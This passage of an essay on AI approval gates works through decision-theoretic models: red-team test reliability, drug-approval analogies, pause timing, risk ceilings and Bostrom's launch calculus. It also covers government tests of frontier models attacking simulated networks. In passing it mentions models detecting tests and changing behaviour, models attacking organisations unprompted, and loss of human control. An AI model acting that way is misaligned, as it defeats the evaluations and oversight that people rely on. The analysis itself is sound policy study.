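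His model may also explain why public arguments about risk become so polarised. For people who don't trust the scientists, the test in effect has a d′ of zero. They rely only on their own estimates of p, L and B, so even a slight imbalance will lead them to want either every restriction removed or the technology shut down. Austria's steady votes against modified crops and Finland's in favour fit this pattern, although domestic politics could produce the same votes without any distrust of science.

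### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe any real crop or model. B, the loss from a wrongful block, is always 1, so L is expressed as a multiple of that loss. The GMO-like case uses p = 0.001 and L = 10, and the AI-like case uses p = 0.05 and L = 1,000.

Without a test, expected loss clearly favors releasing the GMO-like product and blocking the AI-like one. Releasing the GMO-like product has an expected loss of 0.01, compared with almost 1 for blocking it. For the AI-like product, the expected loss is 50 if it is released and 0.95 if it is blocked.

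This example uses a test with normally distributed scores and d′ = 1. For the GMO-like product, the likelihood-ratio threshold for blocking is 999 × 1/10, or about 100, and only about one harmful product in 50,000 scores high enough to be blocked. For the AI-like product, the threshold is 19 × 1/1,000, or 0.019, so a model passes only if its score is at least 53 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a harmful one. Roughly three harmless models in 10,000 pass.

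| Case | d′ | Harmless products that pass | Harmful products that the gate stops | Expected cost per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMO-like | 1 | over 99.99% | 0.002% | 0.010 |
| GMO-like | 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 0.006 |
| AI-like | 1 | 0.03% | over 99.99% | 0.95 |
| AI-like | 2 | 16% | 99.9% | 0.87 |
| AI-like | 3 | 57% | 99.8% | 0.53 |
| AI-like | 4 | 84% | 99.9% | 0.22 |

At d′ = 1, the test is so poor that the AI-like gate minimizes expected loss by blocking almost every model, including nearly all the harmless ones. If the authority lowered its standard until half of the harmless models passed, 16% of the harmful ones would pass too, and the expected loss would rise from 0.95 to about 8.4.

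But with a better test, at d′ = 3, about 57% of harmless models pass, the gate still stops about 99.8% of harmful ones, and the expected loss falls from about 0.95 to 0.53. An authority that had this test but still blocked everything would lose an avoidable 0.42 per model. In the GMO-like case, the same improvement in testing reduces the expected loss by less than 0.004 per product. High stakes therefore justify a strict gate, and here they also make a better test more than a hundred times as valuable.

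The higher the stakes, the better a test has to be before an authority should act on it. If L were a million instead of a thousand, a test with a d′ of 3 would again be almost useless, because the authority could use it to let through only about 2% of harmless models. Letting through 63% of them would require a d′ of about 5.

Unlike blocking everything, the improved gate can release a harmful model. With the d′ = 3 test, the chance that the next model considered is both harmful and released is about one in 8,400. The authority accepts this risk because, on average, the gain from releasing harmless models outweighs the harm. Over a thousand models, however, the chance of at least one such release reaches about 11%, which some people would refuse whatever the gain.

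Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes what makes an AI test good at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Suppose a procedure succeeds with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely with a safe model. The AI-like gate requires a factor of 53, so one failure would not be enough, but two independent failures would give a factor of 81. If the procedure also succeeded with 90% of safe models, a failure would be equally likely with either kind of model and would not help testers tell them apart. Testers therefore need to know how often a procedure succeeds with safe models, as well as with unsafe ones, to judge whether it is a good test.

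A fixed list of questions does much worse when the harm is rare. In another of Kaur's illustrations, an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence that the model is acceptable. By the same formula, lowering the ratio to 0.019 would take about 7,900 prompts without a harmful answer. These figures assume that the trials are independent, which is doubtful if a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

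### How the right error rate varies between diseases

Drug regulators face the same trade-off with much better data. They usually require trials in which a drug that does not work has only a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated what that chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Their estimate was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual standard, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, about half the standard.

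An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also called *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the calculation. A wrongful release is the approval of a drug that has side effects but does nothing for the disease. They estimated its harm as the average burden of adverse effects from medical treatment, which was 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. The harm of a wrongful block is the severity of the disease that the patient continues to suffer. They calculated severity from deaths and years lived with disability, so it reflects existing treatments. They assumed that a new drug is as likely to work as not.

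| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a drug that does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% |

For pancreatic cancer, wrongly blocking a drug does about ten times as much harm as wrongly releasing one. The regulator should therefore refuse a drug only if the trial result is more than ten times as likely to come from a useless drug as from a useful one. For prostate cancer, the two errors do nearly equal harm, though wrongly releasing a drug is slightly worse because of its side effects.

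Montazerhodjat and Lo let the size of the trial vary too. Every additional patient makes the result more reliable but delays a drug that may work. The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has 1,027 patients in each group, while the best one for prostate cancer has 2,414. So a very deadly disease justifies a weaker test as well as a lower standard of proof, because many patients would die waiting for a better one.

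They also ran the calculation backwards to find the disease for which the usual 2.5% standard would be right. With a typical trial design, that disease would have a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, far milder than any of the 25 diseases. They conclude that calling drug regulators too cautious or too bold without specifying the burden of the disease is "uninformed and vacuous".

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The side-effect estimate of 0.07 is the same for every disease, although some drugs are far more toxic than others, and the 50% chance that a drug works is a convenient assumption. Regulators have not adopted this way of setting the standard. According to the commentary *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design approach in the FDA's new guidance is still to calibrate a trial to a conventional error rate.

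In medicine, both kinds of error often harm the same people, so regulators can ask them which they fear more. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that patients with a serious, fast-moving illness may accept more uncertainty for earlier access, while those with a milder condition and existing treatments may prefer to wait. An AI catastrophe, however, could harm people who never used the model and had no say in its release. The willingness of a company or its customers to take the risk is therefore poor evidence about L.

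### Infinite losses

Multiplying p by L works only if L is finite. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that L is infinite for some risks. They call these risks ruin, meaning damage from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses his entire fortune. They treat such a loss as infinite because it would last for all future time.

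They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis where harm stays local, and they think the harm from nuclear power is limited enough for that approach. But they classify GMOs as a threat of global ruin and call for severe limits on them.

If L is infinite, the likelihood-ratio threshold in the blocking rule is zero, so the authority must block whatever the test shows, whether p is 5% or one in a trillion. Modified maize and a frontier AI model would then be treated the same way, as long as someone can describe how each could cause ruin. The National Academies' findings on modified food would not change the decision. Taleb and colleagues accept this consequence, and hold that the absence of ruin so far is no argument against its possibility.

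They are right that a clean record cannot rule out a rare disaster. But they make an exception for natural variation, treating its risk as practically zero because the Earth has survived billions of years of it. That is a judgement about probability based on past experience, and a biologist can make a similar argument about a crop that differs little from its conventional parent. If some small probabilities count as zero, the authority still has to estimate p.

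Kaivanto's more formal reason for insisting on finite losses is that an infinite loss violates an assumption of standard decision theory. The theory assumes that if one outcome is good, another middling and a third terrible, some small enough chance of the terrible one is worth taking to get the good one instead of the middling one. People evidently accept this even when the terrible outcome is their own death, since they drive to restaurants. Extinction would be far worse than one death, but an authority can represent it as a very large finite loss and still compare policies.

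Taleb and colleagues make a stronger argument that does not assume infinite harm. Small risks add up when people keep taking them. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but after 10,000 repetitions the chance that ruin has occurred is about 63%. An authority that judges each AI model separately could have good reasons to approve every one and still end up with a total risk it would have rejected at the start. It therefore needs a limit on the whole series of releases as well as a rule for each one.

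### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Large finite losses can cause a similar problem. If a disaster has a probability of one in a billion and a loss of a trillion, and B is still 1, the expected loss from release is 1,000. Anyone could use this method to block any product by describing a bad enough disaster.

Some arguments for regulating AI come close to this. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, and rely on general agreement that it is above zero. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice. But a probability above zero is too weak a premise to justify an approval gate, because the risk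 that Taleb and colleagues see in GMOs is also above zero.

A common remedy is to ignore any risk below a fixed probability. Kaivanto considers this a mistake because the right cutoff depends on the losses and on the quality of the test. In his model, a very small p outweighs losses that are finite and "non-extreme", but the disputed cases involve losses that are extreme or infinite.

A better reason to distrust such calculations is that nobody can estimate probabilities this small for a new technology. A person who says one in a billion usually has no grounds for preferring it to one in a trillion, yet the choice changes the expected loss a thousandfold. Equally speculative benefits could also cancel the result, as Winter and Bullock argue about infinite stakes. The case for a strict AI gate is much stronger if it rests on probabilities that evidence can inform. In the worked example, the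 case would still hold if p fell from 5% to just above 0.1%, but not if it fell to one in a million.

### Disputed probabilities

Experts disagree about the danger of AI by far more than a few percentage points, but their disagreement affects the decision under the rule only if their estimates fall on different sides of the threshold. With L at 1,000 and no test, someone who puts p at 5% and someone who puts it at 0.5% should both block, while someone who puts it at 0.05% should release.

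The exact value of p matters more when the test is good. At d′ = 3, the authority should pass 57% of harmless models if p is 5%, and 83% if it is 0.5%. Even so, people who disagree about p would then be disagreeing about how strict to be, and both sides would want the test.

It is also easy to use the wrong probability in the rule. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Those answers are about the whole technology over many decades, whereas p is the probability for the one model awaiting approval. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 10% and spreads it evenly over 100 major releases, the probability for each release is about 0.1%. With L at 1,000, that is almost exactly the point where blocking and releasing have the same expected loss.

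So a person can be seriously worried about AI and still have no clear reason to block the next model. An even spread of danger across models is unrealistic, because most of it probably lies with the most capable systems. That would put p well below 0.1% for many models and well above it for a few, which favours making the gate stricter for more capable models over treating every release alike.

### Costs that nobody can list

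Kaivanto himself objects that L and B may be impossible to establish for the most important AI models. He thinks his method can work for a specific product, such as an AI medical device, because officials can list what it is for and how it might fail. They can't do this for a general-purpose model, because careless users will misuse it, criminals will look for uses the developer never intended, and people may combine it with other tools. He concludes that nobody can credibly identify the loss from either error for these models, and that his argument for sandboxes does not extend to them. He adds that interest groups would fight over the numbers anyway.

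*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point by comparing AI with medicine. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how it harms patients. They only need to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts cannot even name all the events they would like to assign probabilities to.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method based on terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over a particular part of Atlanta. Under the proposal, one group would write equally detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to bring neglected dangers into the estimate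 and to restrain excessive fear, because writing out every step of a scenario may show that it is implausible. The method would miss disasters that nobody imagines, so an estimate of L based on it would probably still be too low.

Rough figures are enough for some decisions. If p is 5% and there is no useful test, the authority should block whenever L is more than 19 times B, so it doesn't need to know whether the ratio is 100 or 10,000. If it has a test with a d′ of 3, it does need to know, because it should pass 83% of harmless models when L is 100 times B but only 28% when L is 10,000 times B. Kaivanto's objection is therefore stronger against a finely adjusted gate than against a simple block.

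Every decision to block or release implies a view of the losses, even if the authority refuses to put numbers on them. Montazerhodjat and Lo could work out what the 2.5% standard implies about a disease, and the same can be done for AI. An authority that blocks a model it considers 1% likely to be harmful treats a wrongful release as at least 99 times as bad as a wrongful block. Critics can dispute that ratio if the authority publishes it.

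## When a month of delay is worth its cost

The blocking rule treats approval as a single choice between releasing a product and keeping it off the market, but an authority can also wait and decide later. Each month of waiting loses a month of the product's benefits, but the authority can use that time to learn more about whether the product is dangerous. Engineers may also use it to make the product safer or to prepare defences against it. If waiting brings neither information nor protection, the month is wasted.

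### Information and irreversible releases

Suppose a product has a 5% chance of being harmful. A harmless product provides 1 unit of benefit a month, and a month of study will show for certain whether this one is harmful. Waiting for the study loses 0.95 units of benefit on average, because there is a 95% chance that the authority is holding back a harmless product.

If the authority can recall a harmful product after it has done damage of 10, releasing at once causes average damage of 0.5, which is less than the loss from waiting. If a recall is impossible and the damage reaches 100, releasing at once causes average damage of 5, so the authority should wait. The study is equally informative in both cases, but nobody can act on its result after an irreversible release.

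Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought the idea into environmental economics in the 1970s, and Christian Gollier and co-authors later used it to interpret the precautionary principle in economic terms. A delay has option value only if the authority might learn something that changes its decision. By that standard, most of the years maize 1507 spent in the voting procedure had little option value, even if the feared damage was irreversible.

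The source of the information also matters. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear, from learning by doing, as when wider use exposes a problem that a small trial missed. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) summarises two earlier models in which this difference changes the best policy. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that society learns from adoption itself, which generally favours adopting faster.

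A developer can learn about a frontier AI model by studying it for months before release, but no laboratory can reproduce what millions of users will try. If the missing evidence can come only from use, blocking the model completely prevents both the danger and the learning, and a small supervised release may be a better way to get that evidence.

Koh and Sanguanmoo build a model with both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it cannot scale back down. The firm captures more than its share of the gains or suffers less than its share of the harm, so it tends to scale up too fast. It may also know more about the danger than the regulator does. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result for society, whatever the firm knows and however biased it is.

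The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up by each date. The cap rises quickly after good news and stays where it is after bad news. Below the cap, the firm may go as slowly as it likes. This works because a firm biased towards speed slows down voluntarily only when it has a strong reason to keep its options open, and then society benefits from its caution too. Other policies can give the same guarantee, but the speed limit is the only one that never gives the regulator a reason to switch to a different policy later.

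The theorem does not specify how many months to wait. To set the cap, the regulator has to work out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, which requires estimating the probability of harm and the size of the losses. Kaivanto's doubt that anyone can estimate those losses for a general-purpose model applies here too. Still, the result supports a limit that changes with the evidence rather than a fixed waiting period, which stays the same length whether the news is good or bad.

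### State hazard and step hazard

Protection is harder to account for than information, because the danger can continue while engineers work to reduce it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard accumulates each month that a model of a given capability exists, because the model has more chances to cause harm. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far the technology advances, not how long the advance takes.

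Over a whole period of development, the two add up like this:

total hazard = (state hazard at each level × months spent there) + (step hazard of every advance)

Suppose a company has to pass through ten levels of capability. State hazard, the risk from the models it already has, is 0.1% a month, and step hazard, the risk from each advance, is 0.5% a level. At one level a month, the total is 1% state hazard plus 5% step hazard, or 6%. At half the speed, step hazard is still 5%, but state hazard doubles to 2% because the company takes twenty months instead of ten, so the total rises to 7%. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from the existing model continues.

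Slowing down therefore lowers the total risk only if people use the extra months to make the remaining levels of technology safer. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster development can reduce cumulative risk when staying at the current level is unsafe. A country with dangerous technology and weak defences may be better off moving quickly to the point where its defences are strong.

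An earlier timing model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs the dangers of the current situation against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligent AI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it improves the odds of a safe launch faster than background dangers build up. Binder was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that it would be rational for selfish developers who value their own survival to accept even more risk, since better safety techniques might then encourage them to launch sooner.

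### A risk ceiling with a deadline

The central unknown in a second paper by Gan is how much protection a month of delay provides. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines a regulator who makes two promises. The first is to keep the risk of catastrophe in any one month below a ceiling. The second is that each level of capability will arrive by a deadline, because a rival could otherwise take the lead. The promises and the most important numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed ways to pace American AI development.

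The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A lab uses 50% of its compute (chips and data centres) to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

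Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

The hazard halves each time S rises by 0.69. Safety productivity determines how fast S grows, and nobody has measured it. Gan infers a value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of outside risk assessors and government caps would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. At this "fitted" productivity, one month of safety research with the usual 5% of compute reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

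The scenario's ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.049 a month for three leading companies, or about 0.016 each. The deadline is 12 months, which is how long the AI Futures Project estimates a rival would need to catch up if the leading frontier stopped advancing.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety, so the total is at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 more that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, 30 months is not enough, and no policy can keep both promises.

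That minimum leaves no compute for building the models. A workable plan, which Gan calls learn-then-replay, requires somewhat more productive safety research. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development path a year late with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety research. The lab can keep both promises this way if safety productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value.

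| Policy | Safety productivity, relative to the fitted value | Probability of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | none |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest learn-then-replay plan that keeps both promises | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

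The 8% risk under the plan assumes that safety research has 69% of its fitted productivity, while the 75% risk at full speed assumes the full fitted value. At the lower productivity, the risk at full speed would be above 75%, so comparing the two figures probably understates the plan's benefit within the model.

The more serious problem is that the 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. When Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the required levels of productivity stay at 57% and 69%, but only because the ceiling on the monthly hazard falls in the same proportion, to 0.0018 in the 5% case. The reruns show that a regulator could still keep the promises, but not that customers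 should make the same sacrifice to remove a much smaller danger.

The 13% figure also understates the sacrifice, because customers would get nothing from the lab for 30 months. The five-year loss is low because compute and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes later. If development took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%.

If the authority has good evidence about safety productivity, it can use a shorter plan. At the fitted value, about 7.5 months of initial learning are enough, and customers lose 4.1% of five-year services. An authority that cannot rule out productivity of only 69% has to use the longer plan. Better measurement of safety research would therefore reduce customers' losses even if the research itself didn't change.

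Not knowing how productive research will be also affects which kind of rule is best. A risk ceiling fixes the monthly danger and lets the delay vary. In the simple version that Gan simulates, the one-year delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive as expected, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under a rule that fixes shares of compute, everyone knows the dates in advance but not how much danger will remain.

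Some protection requires no delay. In Gan's companion paper, the lab takes the extra compute for safety from its customers and leaves capability research alone, so every new model arrives on time. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the development period. A regulator would have to show that an approval gate adds enough protection beyond this to justify the months of delay.

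### How much risk economic growth could justify

People lose a lot from delay if advanced AI would make them far richer or healthier. The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reports that the planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The planner accepts much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

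The extinction risk worth accepting for higher income depends heavily on how the value of life rises with income. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a value of zero and life at today's income has a value of 5. If the value of life rises with the logarithm of income, it has no upper limit. A thousandfold increase in income would then justify up to a 58% risk of extinction, and a millionfold increase up to 73%. If the value of life can never exceed 6, neither increase justifies a risk above 17%. These two assumptions can imply the same value for a small pay rise today but very different limits on the risk worth taking with AI.

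Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that, with realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would give up a great deal to prevent extinction. The planner might even forgo AI that could replace all human labour if some risk of extinction remained. This result fails only if the value of life has no upper limit, and even then the planner would spend heavily on making AI safer. Their conclusion supports making sacrifices for safety, and delay is one of several ways to do so.

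Jones argued in an earlier paper that societies should become more cautious as they get richer, because each extra purchase matters less while an extra year of life keeps its value. Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk and concluded that it favours speed. Humanity may already be able to build technologies that could destroy it but still be too poor to spend enough on protection, and faster growth would shorten that dangerous period.

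### Bostrom's case against waiting

None of these costs includes the deaths that occur during the delay. Bostrom puts these at 170,000 a day, from disease, ageing and other causes. Because a superintelligent AI might cure most of those diseases and reverse ageing, he compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

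His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have another 40 years to live on average. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

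which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He treats the 97% as the result of a simple model, and adds complications one at a time.

Discounting, which gives future years less weight than present ones, makes a large difference. The table repeats the comparison with different discount rates and assumptions about life after a successful launch, keeping death rates constant over time.

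| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Quality of life after launch | Discount rate per year | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | same as now | 0% | 97% |
| 1,400 years | same as now | 1.5% | 61% |
| 1,400 years | same as now | 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years | twice as good | 3% | 72% |
| 60 years | same as now | 0% | 33% |
| 60 years | same as now | 3% | 15% |

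The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year, and that medicine could extend life by centuries. A person who expects AI to add only 20 years of life, and who discounts the future at 3%, should refuse a launch with a 20% risk of killing everyone. Even so, the acceptable risk remains far higher than most regulators would tolerate for any product, because this comparison assumes that everyone would otherwise die at the usual age.

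Launching now may be better than never launching but still worse than launching later. When Bostrom's model includes safety research that reduces the danger over time, both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and achieves little if it is slow. Moderately slow progress justifies the longest delays, though these are usually less than ten years. If the danger is extremely high and research barely reduces it, never launching is best in the model.

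Other values also affect when to launch. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait longer, and few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Discounting the future also favours waiting if life after the launch would be no better than before, but it favours launching sooner if life would be far better, because people want the improvement soon. Giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

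Bostrom's argument also lets us estimate how much a month of delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 5 million people die in a month, or 0.06% of the world's population. If AI would have saved them all, a month's delay has to lower the probability that AI kills everyone by more than roughly 0.06 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. Bostrom's models use a higher death rate, one in 40 a year, which raises the required reduction to about 0.2 points.

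Gan's scenario comfortably meets that requirement. A one-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, lowers the 75% probability of catastrophe by about 3 points. If the starting probability is 5%, the same pause lowers it by about 0.4 points, which is still enough. But if safety research is also only a tenth as productive, the reduction falls to about 0.03 points, and the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevents. This comparison assumes that a loss of control would kill everyone, which Gan does not claim. Under that assumption, even someone who counts only people now living may favour delay, and the decision can depend as much on how productive safety research is as on the starting probability of catastrophe.

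Bostrom favours some delay. He advises developers to move quickly to a system that is capable enough, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can examine the actual system instead of a weaker predecessor. He also recommends running tests during the pause, so that developers launch sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad.

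In Gan's main scenario, an earlier pause is better because safety knowledge gained at the start protects everything that follows, while a pause near the end leaves people exposed to an already dangerous model. Gan also tests Bostrom's assumption by letting the productivity of safety research triple as models improve. Pausing immediately is still best unless half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. In that case, the best time to pause is month 9, and waiting until then lowers the final risk by another 3 points. This advantage is small, and a lab's competitors may no longer let it pause by then.

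In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it in favour of speed. The reply was that counting only existing people might be part of a reasonable moral view, not necessarily the whole.

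Leaving out future generations matters more than any discount rate. If people who might live in later centuries count, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, while a delay of a few years does those later people very little harm. In 2003, Bostrom showed that on this view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. His new paper leaves that comparison for later work, so it cannot establish the best timing for someone who cares about both present and future people.

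### When delay buys nothing

Gan's formula for the protection gained from a short pause shows when there is nothing to gain:

value of a month = (safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start of the scenario, the net value of a one-month delay is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so the delay removes roughly a twelfth of the total hazard. The value becomes negative around month 16, when the existing model has become dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. A pause that begins then adds more danger than it removes, even though safety research is just as productive as before.

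A delay is also not worthwhile if nobody does useful safety work during it. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by limiting research compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and one that makes researchers use older models raises it by 16.8. Both rules keep the world in the most dangerous stages for longer without making those stages safer.

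A full pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points in this case. The lab's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab passes through the dangerous levels more quickly afterwards. This lowers the risk only if a rapid advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Many people who worry about pauses think a rapid advance is more dangerous, because it would give society less time to adapt.

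Even a strict safety rule can raise the total risk if research is weak. In Gan's simulation, when research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, a risk ceiling keeps each month's danger low but lengthens development by more than four years. The small monthly risks accumulate to 95%, compared with 75% at full speed. Taleb and colleagues make a similar argument about repeated gambles.

Delay also achieves little if it only changes who builds the dangerous model. Gan uses a deadline to represent a rival and does not model the rival itself. Bostrom warns that a pause could move work underground or to less scrupulous developers. He also fears that badly designed rules would add paperwork and delay useful applications without reducing the real risks. An exemption for national security could shift AI work into military programmes with less public oversight.

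Finally, delay adds almost no protection when there is hardly any hazard ahead. The formula multiplies safety knowledge by the danger it can still prevent, so if that danger is close to zero, as it seems to be for modified food, even excellent research can reduce it very little.

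## Evidence that frontier AI risk is real, and that tests can find it

Delay can reduce a danger only if the danger is real, and no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. Business Today, reporting on a draft American bill, noted that none of the recent AI incidents had caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The bill roughly defines what would count as a catastrophe, since it would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage.

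The case that the risk is real therefore rests on other evidence. Testers have shown that some models can carry out serious computer attacks, and models have attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. The claim that a future model could cause a catastrophe is an inference from these facts, and people disagree about how well they support it.

### What models can do to a computer network

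In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their launch, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version soon succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

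The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody defended it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say how the model would do against a well-defended company.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. Zero Energy has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168.

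Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, had no security staff or real users, and lacked some of the usual Windows protections. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

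But the test may also have understated the danger. Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on them.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reached a more limited conclusion. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, which Irregular considered a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", since nobody was defending AISI's network. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. If that result holds outside the laboratory, an alert security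 team still has a good chance of stopping such an attack.

The strongest claim comes from OpenAI, which classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* quotes OpenAI's claim that the model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI gains when customers think its product is powerful, but it also gave up revenue by restricting access to the model's full cyber abilities, which suggests the claim is more than advertising.

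### A trial in a biology laboratory

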